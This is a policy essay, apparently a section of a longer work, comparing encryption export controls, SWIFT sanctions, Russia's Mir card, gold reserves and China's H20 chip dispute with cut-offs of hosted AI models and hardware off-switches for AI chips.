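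The voluntary design was a bigger problem for investigators than the flaw. Blaze recalls that critics immediately asked why criminals would choose a system the government had said it could decrypt. They also asked why industry should pay for special chips when ordinary software was becoming fast enough to do the same job, and why anyone should trust a cipher the NSA had designed in secret.

AT&T's Clipper phones sold for more than $1,000 each. The only big buyer Blaze mentions is the government, which had promised AT&T a large order in return for its cooperation. No other company released a full product, and the government had given up on Clipper by 1998.

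### The limits on key length

American law let people inside the country use encryption of any strength, but the government classed encryption as a munition and controlled its export under the same laws as weapons. Even someone who wanted to offer a free encryption program for download needed an arms licence.

Before 1996 these rules applied to products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. Late that year the Clinton administration moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department. Companies could export products with 56-bit keys for two years, but only if they submitted a plan to develop products with key recovery. Key recovery was a broader version of escrow in which somebody keeps a way to retrieve the key. Products that already had it could use keys of any length after a single review. The government had failed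 to win support for escrow on its merits, so it offered companies access to foreign markets in exchange for adopting it.

The export versions of Netscape's and Microsoft's browsers had only 40-bit encryption, so the two companies could not give a bank in Frankfurt the same protection as a bank in Chicago. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many, and a 128-bit key, the length foreign companies were selling, has about 300 trillion trillion times as many as a 40-bit key.

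### Counting the foreign products

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, tried to measure how much encryption was available from outside the United States. They searched the web, trade magazines and buyers' guides, and asked for tips on mailing lists. They found 805 products from 35 countries, 149 more than an earlier version of the survey had found in December 1997. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES. They had also bought and downloaded many foreign products over the years, and judged them about as good as American ones on average.

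An industry group, Americans for Computer Privacy, paid for part of the study. The study's count also depends on how thoroughly the researchers searched. Mexico's total rose from one to six because they found five products from a company called Seguridata, which dated from 1996. So some of the 149 additions may have been on sale before the previous count.

Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016), during a later argument about back doors, which are deliberate ways around a product's encryption.

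| Survey | American products | Foreign products | Foreign countries | Foreign share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 963 | 656 | 29 | 41% |
| May 1999 | Not recounted | 805 | 35 | – |
| February 2016 | 304 | 546 | 54 | 63% |

The 2016 total includes 15 products from unidentified countries. The 2016 survey found fewer products than the 1999 survey and hardly any of the same ones, which it attributes to how quickly the internet had changed. It describes both counts as lower bounds.

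Schneier and colleagues say the 1999 study showed that export controls had done nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world. A count of products cannot show this, because Hoffman's team did not know how many there would have been without the controls. They suggested combining their data with economic measures to find out.

### Did the controls create the foreign suppliers?

If export controls pushed buyers toward foreign encryption products, foreign suppliers should have depended on customers American firms could not serve, and should have lost market share once the controls eased.

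The German company Brokat fits the first prediction well. An official advisory panel, whose 1998 report Hoffman and colleagues reprint, said that Brokat had barely existed four years earlier. It broke into internet banking by offering German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and by 1998 it had half the European market. Encryption brought in at most 10% of its revenue, but the export controls had given Brokat a way to win customers, who then bought its other software.

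Other foreign firms used the controls in their advertising. Cybernetica, an Estonian company, promised customers that its product had no "political" restrictions on key length and no back doors. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold software that sent traffic from browsers with weak encryption through its own 128-bit encryption. India's Central Vigilance Commission considered making the country's financial institutions buy Indian security software after a defence research agency warned that American exports were too weak.

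The success of Check Point, an Israeli company that led the world market for firewalls, is harder to explain this way. In early 1999 it earned 45% of its revenue in the United States, where its American competitors could sell encryption of any strength, so it was evidently winning customers who had a free choice. The controls may still have helped it a little there, since a multinational might prefer one product that it could use in all its offices.

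The evidence fits the second prediction poorly. The government relaxed the controls in 2000, yet the foreign share of products was higher in 2016 than in 1997. The two surveys used different methods, so the size of the increase is unreliable, and foreign firms that started because of the controls could have survived after they were relaxed. However, Schneier and colleagues also found that foreign companies rarely mentioned the risk of an American back door in their marketing, which suggests that most were by then selling encryption for other reasons.

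Foreign encryption products also grew in the 1990s for reasons other than export controls. The internet was creating demand everywhere, and much of the expertise was already outside the United States. Swiss researchers had published a strong cipher, IDEA, by 1991, and at least 54 of the foreign products in the 1999 survey used it. When the US government held a competition to replace DES, ten of the fifteen entries came from abroad. Wolfe (1998), in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, expected foreign researchers to gain more opportunities as patents on American ciphers expired. This evidence doesn't show what would have happened without export controls, because the controls were older than most of these products.

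The clearest response to the controls came from American companies. Hoffman and colleagues report that PGP, RSA and Sun bought foreign expertise and kept it abroad so they could ship products from countries with looser rules. The internet boom doesn't explain why a company would keep its new cryptographers abroad, though it does explain why it would want more of them.

On this evidence, the foreign industry would probably have appeared anyway, though with fewer customers. The advisory panel took a similar view, calling the difference between American and foreign controls a serious factor in commercial success but not the only one. The panel also found that the campaign for key recovery had damaged the reputation of products it did not affect. Foreign governments and security firms often told customers that all American encryption had a back door for the US government. This was false, but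 American suppliers would have had trouble disproving it to worried customers.

### What the controls delayed

The government's best argument is that most people never choose an encryption product. They use whatever comes with their browser or telephone, so 805 specialist products matter less than the settings in a few very popular products.

A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, summarised by Hoffman and colleagues, found that American software still dominated world markets, including the encryption market in places where strong products were not available. It also found that the controls may have discouraged American companies from improving the security of their general-purpose software. The study presented this as a harm to industry, but it was a success for an agency that wanted to read foreign messages. Blaze, who opposed the policy, agrees that the threat of losing export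 markets kept strong encryption out of products and standards while the need for it was growing.

Nobody outside government can say how much investigators learned from the extra years of weak encryption, because that information is secret. The weak encryption also harmed ordinary users, because a key short enough for a spy agency to break will eventually be short enough for a criminal to break. In the late 1990s, one British company was already telling customers that amateurs had broken an export-strength key in 56 hours. Blaze adds that engineers were designing the foundations of the web during these years, and that users have lived with the resulting security ever since.

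Experts outside the agencies thought the government could at most delay the spread of encryption. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which included people from the intelligence world, concluded that widespread use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm. It recommended that the government allow exports of DES and gradually relax the other controls without abolishing them. A year later a group of leading cryptographers, including Blaze and Schneier, concluded in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* that a key recovery system on the scale the government wanted would make users less secure and cost a great deal, partly because any store of spare keys would be a target for thieves.

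In January 2000 the Commerce Department simplified the rules. The government had given up trying to weaken everyone's encryption but kept its oversight of the buyers who worried it most. According to the department's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), it still reviewed encryption products before their sale abroad, required reports afterwards, and could examine sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armies and "nations of concern".

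### Apple and the UK since 2025

The argument about spare keys returned in January 2025, when the UK government gave Apple a secret order called a technical capability notice. The order concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature of Apple's iCloud storage service. Apple normally keeps the keys to much of the data customers store there and can decrypt it when it receives a warrant. For customers who turn the feature on, the keys to most of their data exist only on their own devices, so Apple cannot decrypt that data.

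According to court documents described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the notice applied to users worldwide and required Apple to remove the protection where "reasonably practicable" and to provide data under a warrant. Apple withdrew the feature from the UK in February 2025. New British users have since been unable to use it to protect ten kinds of data, including device backups, photos and notes. Apple says that its messages and video calls remain fully encrypted in the UK, and that the feature is still available everywhere else.

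Apple cannot switch the feature off for British customers who already had it. It can only tell them to turn it off themselves if they want to keep their iCloud accounts. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that Apple had still not set a deadline nearly two years later. A supplier that gives its customers the only keys loses some of its power to withdraw a feature, though it can still close their accounts.

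The American government objected to the order because it covered American users. In August 2025 it announced that the UK had backed down, but Apple did not restore the feature. A second notice, limited to British users, followed in September, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new ‘backdoor’ order over Apple encryption*. Apple's first legal challenge ended that October, and the company brought another in 2026.

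For almost two years the British government refused to say whether it had served Apple with a secret encryption notice. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases, confirmed that it had. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, reports that a hearing on its lawfulness is due in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson told Martin that Apple had helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so".

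There are no reliable figures for how many British users have moved their files elsewhere. In 2016, Schneier and colleagues predicted that careful criminals would switch to foreign products, since 44% of those they found were free, and that a back door would mainly catch people too careless or lazy to switch. Martin reports that technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not simply change services once they knew that investigators had access. Both sides could be right about different people. The loss to the police depends on which group commits the serious crimes, just as the loss from users leaving hosted AI models depends on how dangerous those users are.

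### How AI models differ

Key escrow let investigators read messages but not block them. People who refused Clipper phones objected to surveillance and had no reason to fear that someone would disable their phones. Customers of hosted AI models worry about both surveillance and losing access. The 1990s are therefore better evidence of how users react to being monitored than of how they react to being cut off.

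The export controls are also an imperfect match for the Fable order, because they stopped most foreign customers from getting strong American encryption in the first place, whereas Fable's customers lost something they were already using. A bank that had never had the American product could take its time choosing a non-American one, since it had no existing system to replace.

A company can change the AI model behind its software without asking anybody, which makes switching models easier in one respect than switching encryption products. Two people who want a private conversation need compatible encryption products, so a criminal who switches has to persuade his contacts to switch too.

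Frontier AI differs from encryption in cost. A small team can write an encryption program, and users can run it on the computers they already own. After the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a free program for encrypting files and disks, abandoned it in 2014, at least three new versions appeared, in France, Germany and Tanzania. No such group could afford the chips to train and run a frontier AI model. By restricting those chips, governments can exert a kind of control over AI that they lacked over encryption.

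Published weights are about as easy to copy as TrueCrypt, which is why some governments want to restrict publication itself. But a good cipher can protect messages for decades, while a downloaded model soon becomes outdated, and somebody has to pay to train its successor.

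## Payment networks after sanctions on Iran and Russia

A bank that distrusts a payment network needs other banks to join a replacement, whereas someone who distrusts an encryption program can usually replace it alone. Since 2012, the European Union and the United States have forced the main network for international payment messages to drop many Iranian and Russian banks. Russia, China and three European governments have built systems that could replace some of its functions. The most successful was a card system that Russia could order its own banks to use. These systems have struggled abroad, mostly because foreign banks fear losing their dollar business.

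### What SWIFT does

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a cooperative of banks headquartered near Brussels. It carries payment messages but doesn't move the money itself. Suppose a Turkish importer owes a German factory €10,000, and the importer's bank has an account at a German bank. The importer's bank sends the German bank a SWIFT message asking it to take €10,000 from that account and pay the factory. The German bank then moves the money on its own books or through the euro area's settlement system.

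*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how SWIFT became important. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they did not want to depend on a system owned by a single New York bank. Each new member made it more useful to the others. By 2016 it connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

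When SWIFT disconnects a bank, the bank can no longer send or receive messages over its network. Governments choose which banks to disconnect. SWIFT has to obey EU law, and the United States can threaten it with sanctions. A disconnected bank still has its money and can send payment instructions by telephone or email, but that is slow, and the receiving bank has to check each one by hand. Other sanctions usually forbid foreign banks from dealing with the disconnected bank, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from losing SWIFT.

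Iran was the first big case. In February 2012, a US Senate committee backed a proposal to let the government punish SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. In March the EU banned such service, and SWIFT disconnected the banks on the EU's list, including Iran's central bank. Reconnecting them was one of Iran's main aims in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal. After the United States left the deal in 2018, SWIFT disconnected key Iranian banks again, this time against the EU's wishes.

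Western politicians discussed cutting Russia off from SWIFT after it annexed Crimea in 2014, but decided against it. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU made SWIFT disconnect seven Russian banks in March 2022 and three more in June, including Sberbank, the largest. The EU left Gazprombank connected at first because European companies were still paying for Russian gas.

### Mir at home and abroad

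Card payments were the easiest part of the payment system for Russia to take over, because the customer, the shop and both their banks are usually in Russia. In March 2014, Visa and Mastercard stopped serving Bank Rossiya, SMP Bank and a few related banks in response to American sanctions. Within two months, Russia passed a law creating a national card system under its central bank.

The system began by processing other companies' cards. From 2015, every card payment inside Russia had to go through a Russian processing centre, including payments with Visa and Mastercard cards. The centre passes the shop's request to the cardholder's bank and returns the bank's answer, which Visa and Mastercard had previously done themselves. Russia's own card, Mir, followed in December 2015. The government made banks use it for public employees' wages and, later, for state pensions. By the end of 2021, Mir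 handled about a quarter of Russian card payments.

When Visa and Mastercard left Russia in March 2022, the cards that Russian banks had already issued under their names kept working in Russian shops. Under the 2015 rule, the two companies had already stopped processing those payments, so they could not block them. The rule protected the three quarters of payments that Mir did not yet handle. Banks extended the old cards' expiry dates and moved customers to Mir, which had more than half of the market by the end of 2023.

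The same Visa and Mastercard cards stopped working abroad and on foreign websites, and foreign visitors' cards stopped working in Russia. Mir filled only a little of this gap. Banks in Turkey, Vietnam, Armenia and Central Asia accepted it for a while. In September 2022 the US Treasury warned that foreign banks signing new agreements with Mir's operator risked sanctions, and five Turkish banks dropped the card within weeks. When the United States sanctioned the operator in February 2024, most Armenian banks and Kyrgyzstan's card-processing centre stopped accepting Mir.

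Turkey, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan had not joined the sanctions on Russia, but for each of their banks, access to dollars was worth much more than the fees from Russian customers.

### SPFS and CIPS

Russia's central bank also began work in 2014 on SPFS, a replacement for SWIFT's messaging service. SPFS works much like SWIFT on a smaller scale, and Russian banks can use it to message each other without relying on a foreign company. China's central bank launched CIPS, the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System, in 2015. CIPS moves money as well as messages, but only in China's currency, the renminbi. China wanted to make the renminbi easier to use abroad, so it had a reason to build CIPS even without fear of sanctions.

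| System | What it does | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| SWIFT | Carries messages in all major currencies | Around 50 million messages a day in 2024 |
| SPFS | Carries messages, mainly between Russian banks | About a fifth of Russian domestic bank messages in 2021 |
| CIPS | Settles payments in renminbi | 8.2 million payments in 2024, worth 175 trillion yuan (about $24 trillion) |

On these figures, SWIFT carries more messages in a day than CIPS settles payments in a year. This comparison understates CIPS's relative size a little, because one payment can need several messages and about half of SWIFT's traffic concerns securities. CHIPS, the New York system that settles large dollar payments, is a closer match. It handles around $1.8 trillion a day, while CIPS handles roughly $100 billion.

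CIPS also depends on SWIFT, because only a limited number of banks connect to CIPS directly. A bank in Brazil that wants to pay in renminbi often sends a SWIFT message to one of those banks, which then enters the payment into CIPS. A common estimate in 2022 was that about 80% of CIPS payments involved a SWIFT message. If SWIFT disconnected the Brazilian bank, the bank would need another way to send its instructions. CIPS has its own message format and lines, so China could reduce this dependence by persuading more foreign banks to install them.

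Russia has found it harder to attract foreign users to SPFS. In early 2024 its central bank counted about 160 foreign participants in 20 countries. That June the EU banned its banks outside Russia from using SPFS, and in November the US Treasury warned that any foreign bank that joined could face sanctions. Russia built SPFS to escape sanctions, but, as with Mir, Washington could easily identify the banks that were helping Russia by their use of the system.

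### Why INSTEX failed

After the United States left the Iran deal, France, Germany and Britain wanted their companies to keep trading with Iran. In January 2019 they set up INSTEX, a company in Paris, to arrange payments without sending money across Iran's border.

Suppose a French company sells €100,000 of medicine to Iran, and a German company buys €100,000 of Iranian pistachios. INSTEX would have the German buyer pay the French seller. A partner organisation in Iran would have the Iranian medicine importer pay the pistachio grower. Both sellers would get paid without a bank transfer between Europe and Iran.

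This works only if trade is roughly balanced. Iran's main export was oil, and American sanctions had stopped European companies from buying it, so INSTEX had little European money to redirect. INSTEX also at first handled only food, medicine and medical equipment, which American sanctions already allowed, so it was of little use to Iran, which wanted to sell oil.

The bigger problem was that INSTEX, though built by governments, depended on companies to use it. Most European firms large enough to trade with Iran also had customers, banks or investors in the United States, and American officials warned that firms using INSTEX could lose that business. INSTEX completed one transaction, a delivery of medical goods in March 2020 reportedly worth about €500,000. Its owners, which by then included several other European governments, closed it in 2023 and blamed Iran for obstructing it.

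### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman's theory explains why these networks are hard to leave. Banks benefit from joining the system that other banks already use. Over time, most connections run through a few hubs, many of them in the United States or Europe. A government with legal power over a hub can then use it against others. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines this practice as exploiting a position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over its other members.

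Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a government can exploit its control over a network's hub. In the "panopticon effect", it watches what passes through the hub. SWIFT refused to share its records with investigators in the 1990s, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the US Treasury obtained them by subpoena and used them to trace terrorist money. In the "chokepoint effect", the government stops others from using the hub, as happened to Iran's banks. The developer of a hosted AI model can likewise monitor its customers' use of the model and cut off their access.

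A government also needs suitable laws and agencies. The US Treasury has an office that specialises in sanctions, while the EU usually needs all its members to agree before imposing them. Some markets have no hub. Oil, for example, has so many sellers and buyers that no single government can shut a country out of the market.

The theory predicts that governments that fear a cut-off will look for alternatives, so heavy use of the power could weaken it. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, made the same argument in October 2014, saying that the Americans were cutting off the branch they were sitting on. Farrell and Newman thought the United States had more to fear from its allies leaving than from Russia or China, because European countries already control important hubs and could build credible alternatives. INSTEX is evidence that even these allies find it difficult to build them.

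For years the United States avoided using its power over the internet to cut off other countries, partly because it wanted them to keep their networks open and buy from American companies. As a result, huge amounts of foreign data kept passing through the United States, where American intelligence agencies could collect it.

### A model of threats and worse alternatives

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn this reasoning into an economic model. A dominant country supplies a payment service that works better the more countries use it. Every other country has a home system that only its own banks can use. Governments first decide how strongly to favour the home system. The dominant country then tells foreign banks what it wants from them in return for continued access. It might ask for money, or for a costly favour such as refusing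 to deal with Iran. A bank agrees only if

V − T ≥ V°

V is what the bank earns with access to the dominant service, V° is what it would earn without access, and T is the cost of the demand. The dominant country can therefore set T no higher than V − V°, and this gap is the source of its power. If it always demands that much, the bank is left with V° however good the service is. The bank's government then cares only about raising V°, which it can do by keeping its banks off the dominant service, because the home system also improves with use.

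In this invented example, access is worth 100 to a country. Its domestic system is worth 60 if few banks use it and 70 if all banks do.

| Situation | The country keeps | The dominant supplier gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stays, and the supplier demands all it can | 60 | 40 |
| Leaves for its home system | 70 | 0 |
| Stays, and the supplier has promised to take no more than 10% | 90 | 10 |

The country leaves if it expects the supplier to demand everything, even though the home system is worth 30 less than the service it gives up. In the simplest version of the model, every country leaves and the supplier loses all its power. They all end up worse off than if nobody had been able to make threats. Each departure also makes the dominant service less useful to the countries that remain, which gives them another reason to leave.

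The last row shows what happens in the model when the supplier can commit to taking only a small enough share of V. The other countries then gain when V rises, so they keep using the service, and the supplier earns a little instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues see international organisations as one way to make such a commitment, since a supplier's promise is weak if it can drop its own rules whenever it likes.

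Clayton and colleagues call the complete break-up an extreme outcome, which follows from assuming that the supplier takes the whole gap. In their more general model, countries only tend to move away. The model also fits threats better than actual cut-offs, because its banks always accept the demand and never lose access. In the model, the supplier's gain is the user's loss, whereas shutting down a dangerous AI model might protect its users.

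Clayton and colleagues also use 2019 trade data to estimate how much power the United States and China have over other countries. Finance accounts for an outsized share of American power, while nearly all of China's comes from manufacturing. The United States and its allies often supply more than 80 or 90% of the financial services that a country imports, and the last few percentage points of that share matter most. By the paper's formula, losing suppliers with 90% of the market makes imported financial services effectively about 19 times as expensive, compared with about eight times if those suppliers had 80%. A country can therefore gain a lot of protection from a second supplier with a small market share, while still using the first for nearly everything.

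That result supports hedging over exit, as in the earlier example of a firm choosing between AI models. But the firm has a much better alternative than most banks do, because an open-weight model works just as well if no other firm uses it. So an AI supplier can impose much less on its customers before they leave than a payment network can.

In a later paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that a dominant country can gain by pressuring companies rather than governments, because each company considers only its own costs and not the wider value of what it gives up. The Turkish banks' decision to drop Mir fits this explanation well.

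### Dollars and gold

A central bank keeps foreign reserves to pay for imports and support its currency. It holds most of them as bonds and deposits in dollars, euros and other major currencies, and the governments that issue those currencies can freeze these holdings. In February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves, roughly half the total, but they could not freeze the gold in Russia's own vaults.

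Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell (2023), in *Gold as International Reserves*, tested whether countries under sanctions hold more gold. They compared countries over about two decades, controlling for inflation, public finances, trade, gold mining and other influences. Gold averaged 15% of reserves in the sample, and its share was about 2 percentage points higher in countries under financial sanctions by the United States, the EU, Britain or Japan. The difference was 4 points when several of the four imposed sanctions together (5 among emerging and developing economies), and close to zero when only one did. This makes sense, because a country under American sanctions alone can move from dollars to euros.

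Sanctions were associated with about 130 extra tonnes of gold, but by this measure sanctions by a single issuer had the larger effect. Sanctions account for only about 2% of the differences between countries that the statistical model explains, or 6% among emerging and developing economies. In the full sample, domestic gold mining accounts for 34% and the exchange-rate system for 27%.

Arslanalp and colleagues also found that five of the ten largest yearly increases in a country's gold share came within about two years of sanctions. Only three of those five followed Western sanctions, on Belarus and Turkey. The other two followed Russian sanctions on Belarus and sanctions by South American blocs on Paraguay. Neither Russia nor those blocs could have frozen the target's dollars in New York, so the fear of losing reserves is a poor explanation for those two increases.

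*Fool's Gold?* (Arvai, Coimbra and Pinchetti, 2026) follows 37 holders of reserves from 1985 to 2024. It uses newspaper reports of wars, terrorism and diplomatic conflict to measure the political risk facing each country. After an unusually large rise in this risk (one standard deviation), gold's share of reserves grew by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points over the next three years. The response was stronger in countries that vote less often with the United States at the United Nations, which is consistent with a fear of sanctions. But a country that fears war has other reasons to want gold. The study leaves out China because of doubts about Chinese data.

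Low interest rates and economic uncertainty also make gold more attractive. According to Project Syndicate, central banks in emerging markets have more than doubled their gold holdings since the 2008 financial crisis, so the trend began well before the sanctions of 2014. A higher gold price can also raise gold's share of reserves without any purchase. If a central bank has 10% of its reserves in gold and the price doubles, the share rises to 18%. Bindseil, Daskalova and Senner (2026) report that gold reached record prices in late 2025 and then fell significantly in the first half of 2026. Arvai and colleagues adjust for price changes and still find that central banks bought more, with holdings 0.5 to 1.5% higher after two to three years.

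The evidence that sanctions make countries hold fewer dollars is weaker, because most countries keep the mix of currencies in their reserves secret. Both studies compare gold with all foreign currencies together. Countries leaving the dollar do not seem to be moving to China's currency, the renminbi, in large numbers. Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell find in *Our Underappreciated International Reserve System* that the renminbi's share of world reserves has stopped growing, while gold and some smaller currencies have gained.

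Sanctions therefore probably push some governments to hold a few percentage points more of their reserves in gold. Gold is a worse reserve in some ways, because it pays no interest and is expensive to move and guard. A central bank can earn a return by lending its gold, but borrowers want it in London, New York or another recognised centre, where a foreign government could freeze it.

### Eight years' warning

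In Clayton and colleagues' model, governments have to build their alternatives before the threat arrives, because a country that has just lost its financial services cannot quickly create new ones. Russia had eight years to build its own after the 2014 cut-off, which affected only a few banks. SMP Bank's cards were working again within days, but Russia had learned which parts of its payment system foreigners could stop. By 2022, it had replaced those that operated entirely inside the country.

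The sanctions are by far the most likely reason Russia built a national card, because the order to process Visa and Mastercard payments inside Russia came soon after the cut-off and dealt with exactly the problem it had caused. Russia might have built one anyway, since India launched its own card, RuPay, in 2012 without sanctions prompting it.

The extra time helped Russia less where it depended on foreigners. Russia bought gold faster after 2014 and by 2021 held all of its gold at home. By the start of 2022 it had also cut dollars to about a tenth of its reserves, but about a third was in euros. The EU joined the freeze, so moving from dollars to euros gave Russia no protection. Russia also could not make Turkish banks keep accepting Mir.

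The small sanction of 2014 thus disrupted a few banks for a few days, but it also reduced Western governments' power over Russian payments, which weakened the much larger sanction of 2022. An AI customer can prepare a fallback in weeks instead of years, so a brief shutdown over a minor fault could leave a government with less power when a serious fault arises, even if hardly any customers have left by then.

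## Nvidia's H20 chip and the fear of a remote off-switch in hardware

In the summer of 2025 the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the H20, an AI chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, because of a suspected off-switch that nobody had shown to exist. Russia, by contrast, started building its own payment systems after sanctions had actually cut off some of its banks.

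An off-switch in the chip is also the main proposal for overseeing open-weight models. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, but the largest models need advanced chips. A manufacturer could make chips that stop working unless somebody keeps renewing their licence.

### A tracking bill and a summons

The H20 was a weaker chip that Nvidia developed to comply with American export controls. Smugglers were still getting banned chips into China, so in May 2025 members of Congress proposed that exported AI chips report their location. DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* (2025) describes a bill from Senator Tom Cotton that would make the Commerce Department require location checks. In the House, Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced the Chip Security Act, which called for "security mechanisms" to detect "smuggling or exploitation" (Tang, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*, 2025).

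Reporting a chip's location does not switch it off, but the act left room for remote kill switches later, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* mentions a separate proposal for "boot restrictions", which would keep a smuggled chip from starting up.

The Trump administration blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in mid-July. Nvidia then ordered 300,000 more of the chips from its manufacturer, reportedly because Chinese demand was strong. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20.

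The regulator gave little evidence. China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator cited the American lawmakers' proposals and unnamed American experts, who had supposedly disclosed that tracking and remote shutdown technologies for Nvidia chips were "matured". Even if these technologies were mature, the H20 might not contain them. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025) reports the stronger claim that the H20 itself contained both, but the regulator published no test showing this.

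### Nvidia's denial

Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors. Its chief security officer then argued in a post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, that chips should never have them. The post calls a built-in kill switch a gift to hackers because a single flaw could disable machines everywhere, including the medical scanners and air-traffic radar that use Nvidia's chips. It compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake, and cites the failure of the Clipper chip as a warning.

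This is a good argument against a secret switch that works on command. It is weaker against a control that buyers know about and outside experts can inspect, though anyone who stole the master key to such a control could still do enormous damage. Nvidia also had a lot of Chinese sales to protect. A company can't easily prove that a complicated chip contains no hidden function, and American encryption companies had the same difficulty with their products in the 1990s.

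### What happened to sales

Despite the denial, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms by 12 August discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The advice was strongest for government and national security work. That month, as Gomes notes, the US government arranged to take 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China.

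*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by late 2026 Nvidia was telling investors to expect no revenue from China. Nvidia had still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips, but it had stopped selling the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, under US licences. Washington still allows H200 sales case by case, so a US ban does not fully explain why they stopped. Discouragement from China or unattractive licence terms might explain it.

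### Security, industrial policy and supply

China had at least three reasons to steer companies away from the H20. Fear of sabotage would explain why the guidance was strongest where a shutdown or a leak would hurt the state most. American lawmakers were also openly discussing controls of this kind, so Chinese officials did not have to invent the idea.

China also wants its own chip industry, and every company that avoids the H20 is a possible customer for a Chinese chip maker. The notices went beyond firms doing sensitive work. This would make sense if China partly wanted to help its chip makers, but also if it feared a mass shutdown, since that could affect private data centres too. Chinese officials had also put pressure on Nvidia before anyone mentioned a back door in the H20, when the competition regulator announced an investigation of the company in late 2024.

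The third reason was that American export controls had already made the supply unreliable. The US government had blocked H20 sales for about three months, and its decision to let them resume drew objections from senior Democrats and the Republican chair of the House committee on China. A company planning a data centre could not be sure of buying more of the same chip a year later. A remote switch could also disable the chips it already had, which an export ban does not do.

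The export ban had made supply unreliable, and that, together with industrial policy, could have led Chinese officials to issue much the same guidance even if nobody had alleged an off-switch. The allegation, though unproven, gave them a reason they could state publicly. Nvidia's large order suggests that Chinese companies were less worried than their government, and that the pressure to stop using Nvidia's chips came from the state.

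### From location checks to licences

Nvidia has since moved closer to what Congress wanted. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers can use to monitor their chips. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software estimates a chip's location partly from communication delays. A signal in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a message within two milliseconds must be within about 200 kilometres of the sender. The chip's owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer.

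Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to identify the country, but it might not be enough to distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city across the strait.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence monitoring software if they were outside the United States. The software then covered just over 100,000 chips, about a third of the number in Nvidia's single H20 order in 2025. Nvidia's 2025 post had defended monitoring software as something customers chose to use, but these customers will no longer have a choice. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect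 American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays Bloomberg's view that this was a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls. The announcement came shortly before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress, where he admitted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026).

The Chip Security Act is close to becoming law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the annual defence bill. Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the bills needed to join the package, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

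The act's draft text would accept inspections, company statements or signals from the chip as ways to track it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). None of these would switch a chip off, but Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Although the Chinese regulator's claim about the H20 remains unproven, its concern about the direction of American law now looks more reasonable.

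### How an expiring licence would work

These proposals rely on attestation, which lets a chip prove facts about itself. The manufacturer gives the chip a secret key that the chip's owner can't read. The chip uses this key to sign a record of, for example, which software it has loaded or how much computing it has done. An inspector can then check that the record came from a genuine chip and that nobody has altered it.

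A licence could work like this:

1. The manufacturer stores a licensing authority's public key in the chip, where the owner can't change it.
2. The authority signs a licence that names the chip and sets an expiry date.
3. The chip checks the signature and the date itself, without an internet connection.
4. Before the licence expires, the owner applies for another. The authority may ask for an attestation or an inspection first. It can send the new licence online or deliver it physically.
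5. If no new licence arrives, the chip slows down or stops.

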